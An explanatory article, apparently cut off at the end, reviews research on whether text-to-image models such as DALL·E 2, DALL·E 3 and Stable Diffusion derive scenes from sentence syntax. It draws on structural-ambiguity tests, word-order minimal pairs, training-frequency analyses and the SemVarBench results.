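# Do text-to-image models derive a scene from the syntax of a sentence? Evidence from structural ambiguity and indefinite pronouns

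## What would it mean for a picture to follow a sentence's syntax?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) describes current models as increasingly reliable at drawing the objects a prompt states, with the right attributes, number and position. A reader also learns from a sentence's syntax, the way its words combine into phrases and its phrases into a whole, who does what to whom and which description belongs to which person. In 2022 linguists tested OpenAI's model DALL·E 2 on sentences whose meaning depends heavily on syntax, and concluded that it did not build meaning from syntax. Both the models and the tests have changed since. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because a picture has no grammatical structure, so it takes some care to say what it would mean for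 a picture to follow a sentence's syntax.

### The principle of compositionality

Most formal work on meaning starts from the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines it as the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine what the expression means. The constituents are the words and groups of words that the rules of syntax combine to form the expression.

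"The dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" contain exactly the same words. Brackets around the constituents show where they differ:

- [the dog] [chases [the man]]
- [the man] [chases [the dog]]

The meaning of a sentence is built up from its smaller phrases. In the first sentence, "the dog chases the man", "chases" combines with "the man" to form a verb phrase, which is true of anything that chases the man. That verb phrase then combines with "the dog", and the sentence is true if the dog is one of the things that chase the man. In the second sentence, the two noun phrases are swapped, so the same steps yield a meaning in which the man chases the dog. (The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the same procedure to "the kitten sleeps quietly", with one function for each combination.) A picture of a dog running after a man fits the first sentence but not the second, although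 both contain the same words.

The main argument for the principle is that people understand sentences they have never met before, and that someone who understands one of the chasing sentences can normally understand the other. Both facts are to be expected if meaning comes from parts and structure. Critics point to cases in which the meaning of a whole expression seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting, but readers can tell who is chasing whom in the chasing sentences without knowing either.

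### One string, two structures

Word order gives the structure away in the chasing sentences. Often it does not. "The woman saw the man with the binoculars" allows two bracketings:

- [the woman]  [with the binoculars]]. The phrase "with the binoculars" belongs to the seeing. The woman looks at the man through binoculars.
- [the woman] [saw [[the man] [with the binoculars]]]. The phrase belongs to "the man". He has the binoculars, and she may be using nothing but her eyes.

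This is structural ambiguity, where one string of words has two or more readings, or meanings, because it can have two or more syntactic structures. A modifier's attachment is the choice of which word or phrase it belongs to. In *Trees*, a chapter of a linguistics textbook, Anderson, Bjorkman and colleagues (2022) make the same point with "I saw someone with a telescope". Structural ambiguity can also occur without a preposition. In "big dogs and cats", the cats are big under one structure and can be any size under the other.

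The brackets are an empirical claim about English, so linguists can't place them however they like. One test of whether a string of words is a constituent is whether it can move to the front of its sentence. "The book fell, the boy believed" is acceptable, which is evidence that "the book fell" is a constituent of "the boy believed the book fell". The same three words occur in "the boy who put the note in the book fell", but there they are not a constituent and cannot move to the front.

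Berzak, Barbu and colleagues (2016), in *Do You See What I Mean?*, used filmed scenes to show that a scene can match one structure of an ambiguous sentence and not the other. Their collection has 237 ambiguous sentences and 1,679 short videos, and each video matches only one reading of its sentence. For "Claire left the green chair with a yellow bag", Claire takes the bag with her in one set of videos and leaves it on the chair in the other. They staged those scenes to keep the readings apart, but a generated picture may fit both readings or neither. For example, a picture fits both readings of the binoculars sentence if the woman looks through binoculars at a man who is holding a second pair, and it fits neither if the only pair lies on a bench between them.

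A picture also has to show details that the sentence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes this kind of openness from ambiguity with the example of a speaker who has three sisters and announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The listener cannot tell which sister, but the phrase has only one meaning. Similarly, "the dog chases the man" does not specify the dog's breed. A picture must show some breed, so a poodle in one picture and a terrier in the next do not show that the sentence has two readings. Who holds the binoculars, however, depends on the sentence's structure.

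### How a text-to-image model works

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a red cube", which becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". A text encoder then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The encoder is a neural network already trained on large amounts of text or captioned pictures, depending on the model. It processes the tokens together, so the vector for "man" can carry information about the words around it.

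The image generator is a second network, and it turns those vectors and random noise into a picture. Abdulrahman and colleagues set out the method that recent models use. In training, the developers take a picture x₀ (in practice a compressed version of one) and some random noise ε, and mix them in a proportion σ between 0 and 1:

x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

The network receives the mixture, the value of σ and the prompt's vectors c, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise, at σ = 1, and goes the other way in small steps:

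x_new = x + (σ_new − σ)·v(x, σ, c)

Here v is the network's prediction. Because σ_new is smaller than σ, each step removes some of the noise. At σ = 0 a compressed picture remains, and a decoder expands it into pixels. The vectors c enter at every step, and the sentence affects the result only through them.

The text vectors enter the image generator through attention, a calculation that sets how much each part of the input contributes to each part of the output. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) describes a version in which the network compares every patch of the noisy image with every token of the prompt, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to mix information from the tokens into the patch. According to *TIDE* (2026), most of the strongest recent models go further by joining text tokens and image tokens into one sequence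 and running attention over all of it, so the text vectors can keep changing inside the image generator.

A single picture is weak evidence about a text-to-image model because the starting noise is random, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same prompt with different noise gives different pictures. Commercial systems are also harder to test because they often have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the text encoder receives it. When Abdulrahman and colleagues added such a rewriter to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of requirements its pictures met rose from 37.7% to 50.8% on prompts whose content has to be inferred. A rewriter could also settle an ambiguity or introduce a mistake before any drawing begins.

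No one supplies a parse tree, the diagram that the brackets above abbreviate, at any stage. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) make this central to their explanation of why models mishandle ambiguous prompts. A user who types "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope" may intend either reading, but the system receives the same words and, given the same starting noise, returns the same picture. In their example, from the model Sana, the boy has the telescope, so the picture is wrong for a user who meant that the girl has it.

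Models could still use syntax even though they are not given a parse tree. People are not given one either. They work out the structure from the words they hear or read, and a network trained on enough captions might learn to do something comparable. Experiments can test whether it does.

### Fit, sensitivity and representation

Claims that a model does or doesn't "understand syntax" tend to conflate three questions: whether the picture fits a reading of the prompt (fit), whether the picture changes when only the syntax changes (sensitivity), and whether the system represents the structure internally (representation).

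Fit is the easiest to check and the easiest to read too much into. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, give the example of "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat". A picture that shows a cat, a mouse and a chase gets most of the marks for fit, whichever animal is chasing. The language model GPT-4 gave the pictures in this example an average of 85 out of 100 for matching their sentences, but the measure of how much the change in meaning affected the pictures was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is ideal.

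An ambiguous prompt makes it even harder to tell whether a model uses syntax. Suppose a model draws the binoculars sentence 100 times, and the woman has the binoculars in 90 of the pictures. Perhaps the model works out both structures and usually attaches the phrase to the verb, or perhaps it registers only that the prompt mentions a woman, a man, seeing and binoculars, and draws the arrangement most common in its training pictures. Either process could produce this result. An even split would be no more informative, since a model that placed the binoculars at random could produce one too. Only the random noise differs between the pictures, so the experiment can't isolate an effect of syntax. Researchers can still measure which reading the pictures fit more often and how often they fit neither, and compare those figures with people's preferences.

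To measure sensitivity, an experimenter needs a minimal pair, which is two prompts that differ only in the feature under test, such as word order. For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built 400 such pairs of captions, each pair with two photographs, to test systems that match pictures to text. In one pair, the first caption describes a tree in a shopping cart, and the second uses the same words to describe a shopping cart in a tree. The researchers point out that a "bag of words", a record of which words occur but not of how they are arranged, cannot do well on these pairs.

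This also applies to drawing. A model that ignores word order produces the same distribution of pictures for "the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog". Let p be the share of pictures in which only the dog is chasing. The model is right p of the time on the first prompt and at most 1 − p of the time on the second, so its average accuracy is at most one half. On an ambiguous prompt, where either scene counts as correct, the same model could score 100%.

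A result above one half shows that the model is sensitive to word order, but not that it uses structure, because the rule "the first animal or person named does the chasing" is enough for this pair. Zhu and colleagues address part of this problem by comparing the original sentence with two variants. One reorders the words and changes the meaning, while the other rewords the sentence and keeps the meaning, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. A model that follows the meaning should change the scene only for the first variant. Their score is therefore the shift that comes with the new meaning minus the shift that comes with the rewording.

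Failure on a minimal pair can also have more than one explanation. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) tests DALL·E 3, the successor to DALL·E 2, with prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit" and its reverse. If a model draws the tiger chasing the rabbit both times, it may have failed to distinguish the sentences. Or it may have distinguished them but still drawn the tiger as the chaser because of a strong bias from training, since few training pictures are likely to show a rabbit chasing a tiger.

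Attachment is especially hard to test because the two readings of the binoculars sentence have the same words in the same order. Each reading therefore needs an unambiguous paraphrase, such as "the woman used the binoculars to see the man" and "the woman saw the man who had the binoculars". If the model draws both scenes correctly, its pictures for the ambiguous sentence reflect a preference rather than an inability to draw one of the scenes. eCampusOntario's textbook appendix *PSRs and Flat Tree Structures* warns students that a paraphrase must not itself be ambiguous. For example, "the woman saw the man using binoculars" still has both readings.

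Paraphrases have a drawback too: they add new words, and a word like "used" may cause an effect that the experimenter credits to syntax. A stricter test keeps the same words and moves the clause, as in "the woman who had the binoculars saw the man" and "the woman saw the man who had the binoculars". Each sentence has one natural reading, so the woman should have the binoculars in the first picture and the man should have them in the second.

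Even a perfect record on such pairs would not show how a model represents sentences. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, distinguish compositionality as a claim about meanings from compositionality as a claim about how language users work meanings out. They illustrate the difference with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates that combine into 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might have memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. Both would behave identically on those 100 sentences. Evans suggested teaching both speakers a sentence with a new name and seeing who can understand the other sentences that contain it. The alternative is to examine how each speaker processes sentences internally.

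Looking inside a text-to-image model is complicated because it has two networks, a text encoder and an image generator. Spingarn and colleagues caution that the encoder's vectors can contain information about structure that the generator doesn't use, so finding a parse in the vectors would not explain the picture. They instead replace the vectors with versions that lack the context of the sentence and check whether the pictures get worse.

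## What did the 2022 tests of DALL·E 2 find?

Researchers outside OpenAI could not examine DALL·E 2's text encoder or image generator directly, so in 2022 linguists and other critics could only test it by entering sentences and judging the pictures. In April, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* on fourteen deliberately difficult prompts, with ten pictures for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, and none produced ten correct pictures. The model usually drew the features that a prompt named, but not always on the correct object.

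Marcus and his co-authors tentatively concluded that compositionality was a particular problem for DALL·E 2, but their prompts were also difficult in many other ways. One described a barefoot Abraham Lincoln touching his toes while George Washington did chin-ups in boots, and a model could get that scene wrong even if it parsed the syntax correctly.

*DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, October 2022) used shorter sentences and sorted them by grammatical phenomenon. The claim that DALL·E 2 does not build meaning from syntax comes from this paper.

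### Forty sets of prompts

Leivada and colleagues chose eight phenomena that linguists have studied at length and wrote five sets of prompts for each. Most sets consist of a single sentence, but about a third combine different versions, such as "The man paints a picture of him" and "The man paints a picture of himself". They ran the prompts in August and October 2022, reported the first set of pictures for every prompt without selecting among them, and then ran a replication. Reporting the first pictures addresses the worry that critics keep trying until they get an embarrassing result.

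DALL·E 2 returned four pictures per prompt at the time, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), so the whole study rests on a little over 200 pictures. The score for a set is the percentage of its pictures that fit the prompt, and the authors give a brief reason for each score. Averaging the five scores for each phenomenon gives these results:

| Phenomenon | Example prompt | Average score |
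|---|---|---|
| Structural ambiguity | The man saw the boy in his car | 50% |
| Comparatives | The plate has more peas than carrots | 45% |
| Binding (what "him" and "himself" refer to) | The boy looks at a picture of himself | 40% |
| Word order | The dog is chasing the man | about 33% |
| Negation | A tall woman without a handbag | 25% |
| Ellipsis (leaving out a repeated word) | The man drinks water and the woman orange juice | 25% |
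| Coordination (joining clauses with "and") | The boy wears a red hat and the girl wears a blue tie | 20% |
| Passives | The plate was broken by the woman | 5% |

The average over all forty sets is about 30%. Structural ambiguity has the highest score of the eight, even though linguists picked these sentences because they are tricky. This may be because an ambiguous sentence gives a model two ways to be right.

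Scores for single prompts are very rough because each prompt has only four pictures, so each picture counts for 25 points. A model that is right half the time will get one or none right out of four in 31% of cases. Results also varied widely in the earlier tests. Marcus and colleagues asked three times for a couple in evening wear caught in a downpour with no umbrellas. The first batch of ten had eight pictures without an umbrella. The second, which asked for an oil painting, had five, and the third, which used a probably identical caption to the second, had two.

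It is also unclear whether DALL·E 2 always received the exact sentences that the linguists typed. In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique, applied "at the system level", to diversify the people in pictures when a prompt did not specify race or gender. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, and it may have altered the prompts.

### The three attachment prompts

In "The man saw the boy in his car", the modifier "in his car" can attach to the seeing, which puts the man in the car, or to the boy, which puts the boy there. Leivada and colleagues judged that two of the four pictures fit one of the sentence's two meanings. The sentence arguably has at least four, since "his" can refer to the man or the boy under either attachment. A picture can show who is in a car but rarely who owns it, so the prompt can only be used to test where people sit. Even then, a picture with both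 of them in the car would be hard to assign to one reading.

For "The man saw the lion with the binoculars", one of the four pictures showed a man looking at a lion through binoculars. The authors counted the other three as wrong. This is the lowest score among the ambiguity prompts, mostly because the pictures failed to show either reading. The successful picture matches the reading in which "with the binoculars" modifies the verb. It is also the scene that anyone would expect from the words "man", "lion" and "binoculars" in any order, because lions do not use binoculars.

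DALL·E 2's preference was clearest for "The boy saw the girl using a magnifying glass". Three of the four pictures showed a boy looking at a girl who was using the glass, and none showed him looking at her through it. DALL·E 2 drew the reading in which "using a magnifying glass" is a reduced relative (a relative clause without "who was"), rather than the one in which the phrase describes how the boy saw her.

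Three usable pictures are too few to show that DALL·E 2 had only one structure for this sentence. If the model drew each reading equally often, all three would still show the girl with the glass one time in eight. A consistent preference would not be a defect by itself either, since a person asked to draw the sentence once would also have to pick a reading.

The preference could also come from word proximity rather than syntax. "Girl" stands right next to "using a magnifying glass", so a model that tied each description to the nearest person or animal would always draw the girl with the glass. The same rule would give the binoculars to the lion, but the one successful picture did not show this. Perhaps the model relied on proximity when both scenes were plausible and on plausibility when only one was. Four pictures per sentence are too few to settle this, and the tests did not include unambiguous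 paraphrases such as "the boy used a magnifying glass to see the girl".

### Three boys and two cars

The paper also classes two other prompts as structural ambiguity, although neither involves attachment. Both depend on the word "each", which applies a description to every member of a group separately.

For the prompt "There are three boys and each is wearing a hat", two of DALL·E 2's four pictures were correct. In the other two, not every boy had a hat. The model may have mishandled "each", or it may have had trouble drawing three similar figures with the same item of clothing. A prompt without "each", such as "three boys wearing hats", would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

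Leivada and colleagues tested two prompts that describe almost the same scene, "Two cars painted different colors" and "Two cars each painted a different color". All four pictures for the first prompt were correct. For the second, the model tended to produce cars that were each painted in several colors. DALL·E 2 could evidently draw two cars in two colors, so its trouble with the second prompt had to do with the wording. This comparison is some of the best evidence in the study for a failure of language rather than drawing.

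The paper's account of these pictures is inconsistent. In the main text, the authors write that the prompt with "each" uniformly produced multicolored cars, but also that one of its pictures was right. In the appendix, they give the whole set a score of 50% and report that two pictures from the "bottom rows" show distinct colors. The 50% score would fit if the set had three prompts, the third being the same string without "each" ("Two cars painted a different color"). Six of the twelve pictures would then be right: all four for "different colors" and two from the other prompts. One of those two might be the picture the authors call right in the main text, but the appendix has no separate scores for the prompts.

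The string without "each" is of limited use as a test, because "two cars painted a different color" can mean that both cars have been repainted in the same new color. A picture of two green cars would then be a fair response. With "each", and no other color mentioned, the phrase most naturally means that the two cars differ in color. The difference in results between the two wordings is also based on only one or two pictures.

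### The other seven phenomena

The tests of word order had the most lopsided results. Three of the five sets pair a sentence with its reverse: a dog chasing a man, a man watering a plant, and a mother combing a boy's hair. If the rows of pictures follow the order of the prompts, DALL·E 2 got 8 of 12 pictures right for the original sentences and 0 of 12 for the reversed ones. It drew the man watering the plant every time and never drew the plant watering the man. The total of 8 out of 24 is below the half that a model can get right on such pairs while ignoring word order. The result therefore gives no sign that word order mattered, although a strong bias toward familiar scenes, as with the tiger and the rabbit, could have hidden its effect.

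The other two word-order sets each use sentences that mean the same thing, such as "The man gave the letter to the woman" and "The man gave the woman the letter". Five of the eight pictures for the letter set were right (62.5%, though the appendix lists 67.5%). The other set replaces the letter with a comb, and none of its eight pictures was right, because the man was holding the comb in all of them. The syntax is identical in the two sets, so the difference must come from the nouns, chance or the scoring. Scoring may well matter, because a man in the middle of handing over a comb is still holding it.

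DALL·E 2 did worst on passive sentences, and its usual mistake was to leave out a person. When the prompt said that a plate, a jar or a flowerpot was broken by someone, it never drew a person who matched the prompt. The authors accepted only one picture for the five passive prompts, which showed a man for "The glass was broken by the man". One set of prompts also included the active sentence "The woman broke the vase", and the pictures for that sentence failed too, since none showed the vase breaking or broken. So although the low score on passives strongly suggests that the model could not interpret the passive, in which the subject is the thing acted on, the passive can't be the whole explanation for that scene.

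Two prompts allow a similar comparison for ellipsis, although the paper lists them under different headings. In "The man drinks water and the woman orange juice", the reader has to supply the verb "drinks" for the woman. No picture showed the man drinking water. The coordination prompt "The man is drinking water and the woman is drinking orange juice" includes both verbs, but the man had orange juice in every picture. Since DALL·E 2 failed to give the man water with or without the ellipsis, the difficulty lay in giving different drinks to different people, which takes some syntax but is not specific to ellipsis.

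In the coordination tests, DALL·E 2 succeeded completely on one prompt, drawing a woman eating a red apple and a man eating a green one. It failed completely on the others: no girl wore a blue tie, no man washed the floor, and no cat wore two red socks. In the negation tests, it drew what the prompts excluded. Every "tall woman without a handbag" had a handbag, and every tree described as "not green or black" was green. A model that responds to the word "handbag" but not to "without" would make this kind of error.

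In the tests of comparatives, DALL·E 2 drew more strawberries than cucumbers in every picture when the prompt called for more cucumbers. When the prompt called for more peas than carrots, it did so in three of four pictures. Each scene had a second wording with the same meaning ("fewer carrots than peas"), and the scores did not change. But neither scene had a prompt with the opposite meaning, so the matching scores do not show that the model understood the comparison. A model that always drew plenty of peas and a few carrots would have scored just as well.

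The binding prompts test whether DALL·E 2 depicts "himself" as the subject of the sentence and "him" as somebody else. Scores ranged from 0% for a man painting a picture of him or himself to 75% for a boy looking at one. Many of the failed images did not clearly show who was in the painting or photograph. These images did not match the prompt, but they are little evidence of how the model treated the pronoun.

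### What Leivada, Murphy and Marcus concluded

Leivada and colleagues concluded that DALL·E 2 could not reliably infer meanings consistent with a sentence's syntax, and that its failures reflect a qualitative difference from how people process language. They saw this as a challenge to claims that such systems understand human language. They also published the prompts as a benchmark for later models. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* reports that DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2 on compositional scenes but was still unreliable, especially with many objects and relations.

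The authors acknowledge that there is no agreed accuracy threshold for success, and their own results vary greatly with the threshold chosen. At least one picture was right in 23 of the forty sets, more than half were right in nine, and all were right in one. Marcus and colleagues had already argued that the right measure depends on the use. A graphic artist who picks the best of ten pictures can ignore the other nine, whereas a safety-critical application needs a much higher standard. Neither standard measures sensitivity to syntax. Measuring it requires minimal pairs, and the forty sets contain few apart from the reversed sentences and the two cars.

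The word "reliably" in the study's title is well supported. A score of about 30% on short, everyday sentences is poor by almost any standard, and allowing for bad luck with individual prompts would not plausibly make it good. The claim of a qualitative difference is harder to establish because it concerns how the model produces a picture, not how often the picture is right. A system could process syntax much as people do and still fail often because it draws badly.

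The pattern of errors is more informative than the average. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues write in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025) that the DALL·E 2 study documented a bias toward lexical statistics (which words tend to occur together) over grammatical structure. The handbags and the plant that never waters the man both fit that description. But in the DALL·E 2 study, Leivada and colleagues did not measure how common each scene was in the model's training data, which OpenAI had not published. They could infer the bias from the errors but not test it directly, as later experiments on other models have tried to do.

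Their comparison with people also has a gap. They write that young children routinely master all eight phenomena, relying on earlier studies of children. One of these, Zimmer's *Children's comprehension of two types of syntactic ambiguity* (2017), used the sentence about the boy, the girl and the magnifying glass. Twenty-six children aged three to five heard ambiguous sentences in contexts that supported one reading or the other, and they generally accepted both. DALL·E 2 had no context and had to produce a scene rather than accept or reject one. A child who accepts both readings might still draw the girl with the magnifying glass every time. *A comparative investigation of compositional syntax and semantics in DALL·E* (2025), by Murphy, de Villiers and Morales, made a closer comparison by giving DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 sentences from children's comprehension tests.

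## Do models use word order when the sentence has only one meaning?

"The man saw the lion with the binoculars" is ambiguous, while "The man with the binoculars saw the lion" has one natural reading. The two sentences contain the same words, so a model that ignored word order could not distinguish them. It also could not choose between the two parses of the first sentence, because the parses depend on word order. Sentences with a single meaning therefore serve as the control for every test of ambiguity. Passing this control does not prove that a model parses sentences, and a model may fail it only because it is biased toward familiar scenes.

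The 2022 word-order prompts were too few to settle the matter even for DALL·E 2. Later studies used more prompts and more models.

### Fifteen simple relations

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) gave DALL·E 2 prompts built on fifteen relations that psychologists and linguists treat as basic. Eight are physical (in, on, under, covering, near, occluded by, hanging over and tied to), and seven are agentic, in which an agent acts on someone or something (pushing, pulling, touching, hitting, kicking, helping and hindering). For each relation they sampled five pairs from a list of six objects and six agents, which gave 75 short prompts such as "a box on a knife" and "a monkey touching an iguana". They kept the first 18 pictures for each prompt. Each of 169 people looked at the pictures for ten prompts and selected every picture that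 matched the prompt.

On average, participants accepted 22.2% of the pictures, with a higher rate for agentic prompts (28.4%) than for physical ones (16.9%). "Touching" had the highest average, at 42%, and only "touching", "helping" and "kicking" were significantly above 25%.

The average for "touching" combines very different results. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suspect that prompts with "child" and "bowl" tend to produce a child touching a bowl whatever the verb, because of the training pictures. They also suspect that generous raters raised the score for "helping", since a picture of one robot touching another could pass for help.

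Much of this has little to do with word order. If a monkey touches an iguana, the iguana also touches the monkey, so a model could ignore the order of the nouns and still draw the scene correctly. The same goes for "near". DALL·E 2's failures on these prompts show that it had trouble with relations, or with drawing two particular things together, even when the order of the nouns didn't affect the meaning.

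Conwell and Ullman come closest to a reversal in an illustration outside their main experiment. DALL·E 2 easily drew "a spoon in a cup" but not "a cup on a spoon", and they conclude that it succeeded on the first because its training images included many spoons in cups. But the two prompts also use different prepositions, and a cup balanced on a spoon is awkward to draw. Their explanation can be tested if the training data are public.

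### How much does training frequency explain?

Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data are public, so Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, could count how often its captions described a given scene. They ran an automatic parser over about 1.3 billion captions and extracted triads of subject, verb and object, such as (astronaut, ride, horse). About a tenth of the captions yielded one. They wrote prompts for 769 triads, including some with the subject and object swapped, and generated one picture for each. Five people rated how well each picture matched its prompt, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

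The analysis is a regression, which estimates the effect of each count while holding the others fixed. Leaving out the terms for single words, it has this form:

rating = a + b₁·log₁₀(N_same + 1) + b₂·log₁₀(N_reversed + 1)

N_same is the number of captions with the prompt's own triad, and N_reversed is the number with subject and object swapped. Because the counts are on a logarithmic scale, b₁ and b₂ are roughly the change in rating for a tenfold increase in captions. The effects varied with which order the captions contained:

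| Orders found in the captions | Effect of the prompt's own order (b₁) | Effect of the reversed order (b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt's order | +0.31 | none to measure |
| Both, with the prompt's order more common | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both, with the prompt's order less common | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Only the reversed order | none to measure | −0.06 (not significant) |

The first column of effects solidly supports the idea that familiarity helps. When the prompt's word order occurred more than 100 times in the captions and no other order of its words did, 18 of 26 prompts produced a picture that raters accepted.

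The second column gives weaker support for the study's best-known claim. The abstract says that the picture for "horse riding astronaut" tends to be poor if "astronaut riding horse" is frequent in the training data. That prompt belongs in one of the last two rows, where the effect is small and not statistically significant. The large effect of −0.40 comes from prompts in the more common order, which did worse when the rarer order was also fairly frequent. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge later in the paper that they found no strong evidence that models fail to show the horse riding because astronauts are so often the riders.

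The role a noun usually plays was a better predictor for the never-seen scenes. Where the captions contained only the reversed order, the rating fell by 0.19 for each tenfold increase in how often the prompt's subject appeared elsewhere as an object. On this account, models get "a ball chasing a dog" wrong mostly because balls are usually the thing being chased, whether by a dog or by something else.

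Frequency effects don't show whether a model uses word order, though. A model that ignored word order might choose between the two scenes in proportion to their caption counts, drawing the requested one with probability N_same / (N_same + N_reversed). Its ratings would then rise with N_same and fall with N_reversed. A model that used word order but drew unfamiliar scenes badly could produce the same pattern. The average ratings, 0.50 for prompts in the more common order and 0.46 for their reversals, don't separate these possibilities either. The gap looks too small for a model that always draws the more common scene, but some of the verbs, such as "play", describe scenes that look much the same in both directions, which would also narrow the gap.

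The counts are also noisy. When the researchers checked 100 of the parsed captions, they judged that 36 should not have yielded a triad. Common scenes may also be easier to draw for reasons other than their frequency. Lovering and Pavlick say their evidence suggests, but does not definitively show, that the models use a "mix-and-match" mechanism instead of an abstract rule for combining words.

### Separating a change of meaning from a change of words

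In the SemVarBench benchmark, Zhu and colleagues compare each sentence with two variants. The test set has 648 of these groups of three. In one template, the original sentence is "a dog is using a wheelchair and the dog is next to a person". Swapping "dog" and "person" changes the meaning, because the person is now using the wheelchair. Swapping the clauses on either side of "and", or using the passive, keeps the meaning the same.

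A judge model, a vision-language model that decides how well a picture fits a prompt, gives each pairing of sentence T and picture I a score S(T, I) from 0 to 1. Half of the score is for the objects and half is for the relations. Write T₀ for the original sentence, T₁ for the variant with a new meaning, T₂ for the variant with the old meaning, and I₀, I₁ and I₂ for their pictures. The benchmark then computes:

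γ_new = |S(T₀, I₁) − S(T₀, I₀)| + |S(T₁, I₁) − S(T₁, I₀)|

γ_old = |S(T₀, I₂) − S(T₀, I₀)| + |S(T₂, I₂) − S(T₂, I₀)|

κ = γ_new − γ_old

If a model correctly draws both "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a mouse chasing a cat", each picture scores 1 with its own sentence and 0.5 with the other, where the animals are right but the chase is wrong. γ_new is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the model also draws the right scene for the passive version, γ_old is 0 and κ is 1. A model that always draws the cat chasing the mouse gets a κ of 0. A model that assigns the roles at random also averages 0, because its pictures vary as much when the meaning stays the same as when it changes. Because the formula uses absolute values, a model that reliably drew the opposite of each sentence would also score 1, so κ needs to be read alongside the ordinary score for fit.

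Zhu and colleagues generated one picture per sentence with each of thirteen models. These are the 2024 results with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Average fit | γ_new | γ_old | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Stable Cascade | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
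| DeepFloyd IF | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| PixArt-alpha | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Kolors | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Midjourney 6 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

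The older models' pictures changed from sentence to sentence, but hardly more when the meaning changed than when only the wording did. Without the second variant, Stable Diffusion 1.5's γ_new of 0.34 could have been mistaken for sensitivity to syntax.

The scores probably understate what the models could do. A judge that cannot detect who is chasing whom gives a correct pair of pictures a κ near zero, and the judges' scores for CogView-3-Plus correlated with people's at 0.54 at most. The scores also depend on the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the two leading models only 0.10 and 0.09, but all four judges put the same two models at or near the top.

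The average over all sentences doesn't show how much scores differed between kinds of meaning. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, many models scored above 0.4 when the variants swapped colors, but mostly below 0.1 in the other categories. Ideogram 2 averaged 0.07 for relations. The models that scored above 0.4 on colors evidently did use word order, so "bag of words" is too sweeping a description of them. But to get colors right, a model may only need to attach each color to the noun beside it, while a verb like "chasing" requires it to give two nouns different roles.

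Zhu and colleagues also tested whether unbalanced training data explain why models confuse who does what to whom. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 80 pictures of cats chasing dogs and 80 of dogs chasing cats, then prompted it for chases between other pairs. The model drew 3 of 30 correctly in each direction for a mouse and a cat, and 4 and 5 of 30 for a bull and a man. They conclude that the problem lies in understanding the relation rather than in unbalanced data. The experiment does not establish this, because 160 pictures can do little to offset the original training set. But the equal scores for the mouse and the cat suggest that a bias toward the usual scene was not the main obstacle, since that bias should have produced far more cats chasing mice than mice chasing cats. Instead, the model often left out an animal or drew two animals with no chase.

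Another fine-tuning method had more success. *Role Bias in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports better role assignment on rare scenes such as "mouse chasing cat" after training on intermediate ones such as "mouse chasing cheese", in which the mouse is also the chaser. This fits Lovering and Pavlick's finding about the roles that nouns usually play. However, the training could introduce a mild bias against the reverse of the intermediate scenes. A model that had learned a general rule for subjects and objects shouldn't need separate training on scenes in which the mouse is the chaser.

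### DALL·E 3 and reversed prompts

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's experiment with DALL·E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They generated ten pictures per prompt and checked that the system had not rewritten the prompt first. This check removes one of the uncertainties in the DALL·E 2 studies. Participants accepted more pictures from DALL·E 3 than from DALL·E 2 for every relation that both studies tested, and they accepted over 80% of DALL·E 3's pictures for "on", "near" and "in".

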